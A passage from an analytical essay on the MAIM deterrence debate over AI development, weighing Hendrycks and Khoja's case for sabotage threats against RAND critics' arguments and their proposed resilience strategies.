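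A threat can also be believable and still fail to deter. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argue this in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), a critique of MAIM that Hendrycks and Khoja quote and answer. They say a state loses essentially the same thing whether it gives up its AI project or has it sabotaged, which would make $X$ in the inequality above close to zero. A secret run is then worth trying however good the warning is, as long as there is some chance of finishing it. They also worry about premature attacks based on poor intelligence, and they describe the threat of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive".

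Hendrycks and Khoja call the threat of attack self-defense against a bid for total power. They answer the critics' main argument by saying that a determined racer would still have to pay to protect its project, leaving less for research, and would face growing pressure. In effect, they claim that a racer would lose more than the critics think. They are probably right when an attack would destroy chips that take years to replace or would lead to a wider war. The critics have the better case when a cyberattack would ruin only one training run, because the host can start again.

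Two of the three RAND critics have since proposed other ways to keep a crisis stable. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the American AI industry resilient, drawing on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A state whose nuclear forces can survive a first strike doesn't have to launch them at the first ambiguous radar signal. Similarly, a country whose AI industry could survive an attack would have less reason to panic at an alarm from one of its sites, and its rival would gain less by attacking early.

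Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, advise against hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. For the 2 percent alarms, resilience looks like the better choice, since it gives everyone time to find out what happened. For a real alarm it could be worse, because the rival would know that a dangerous run was under way and have no reliable way to stop it unless the host agreed to stop it.
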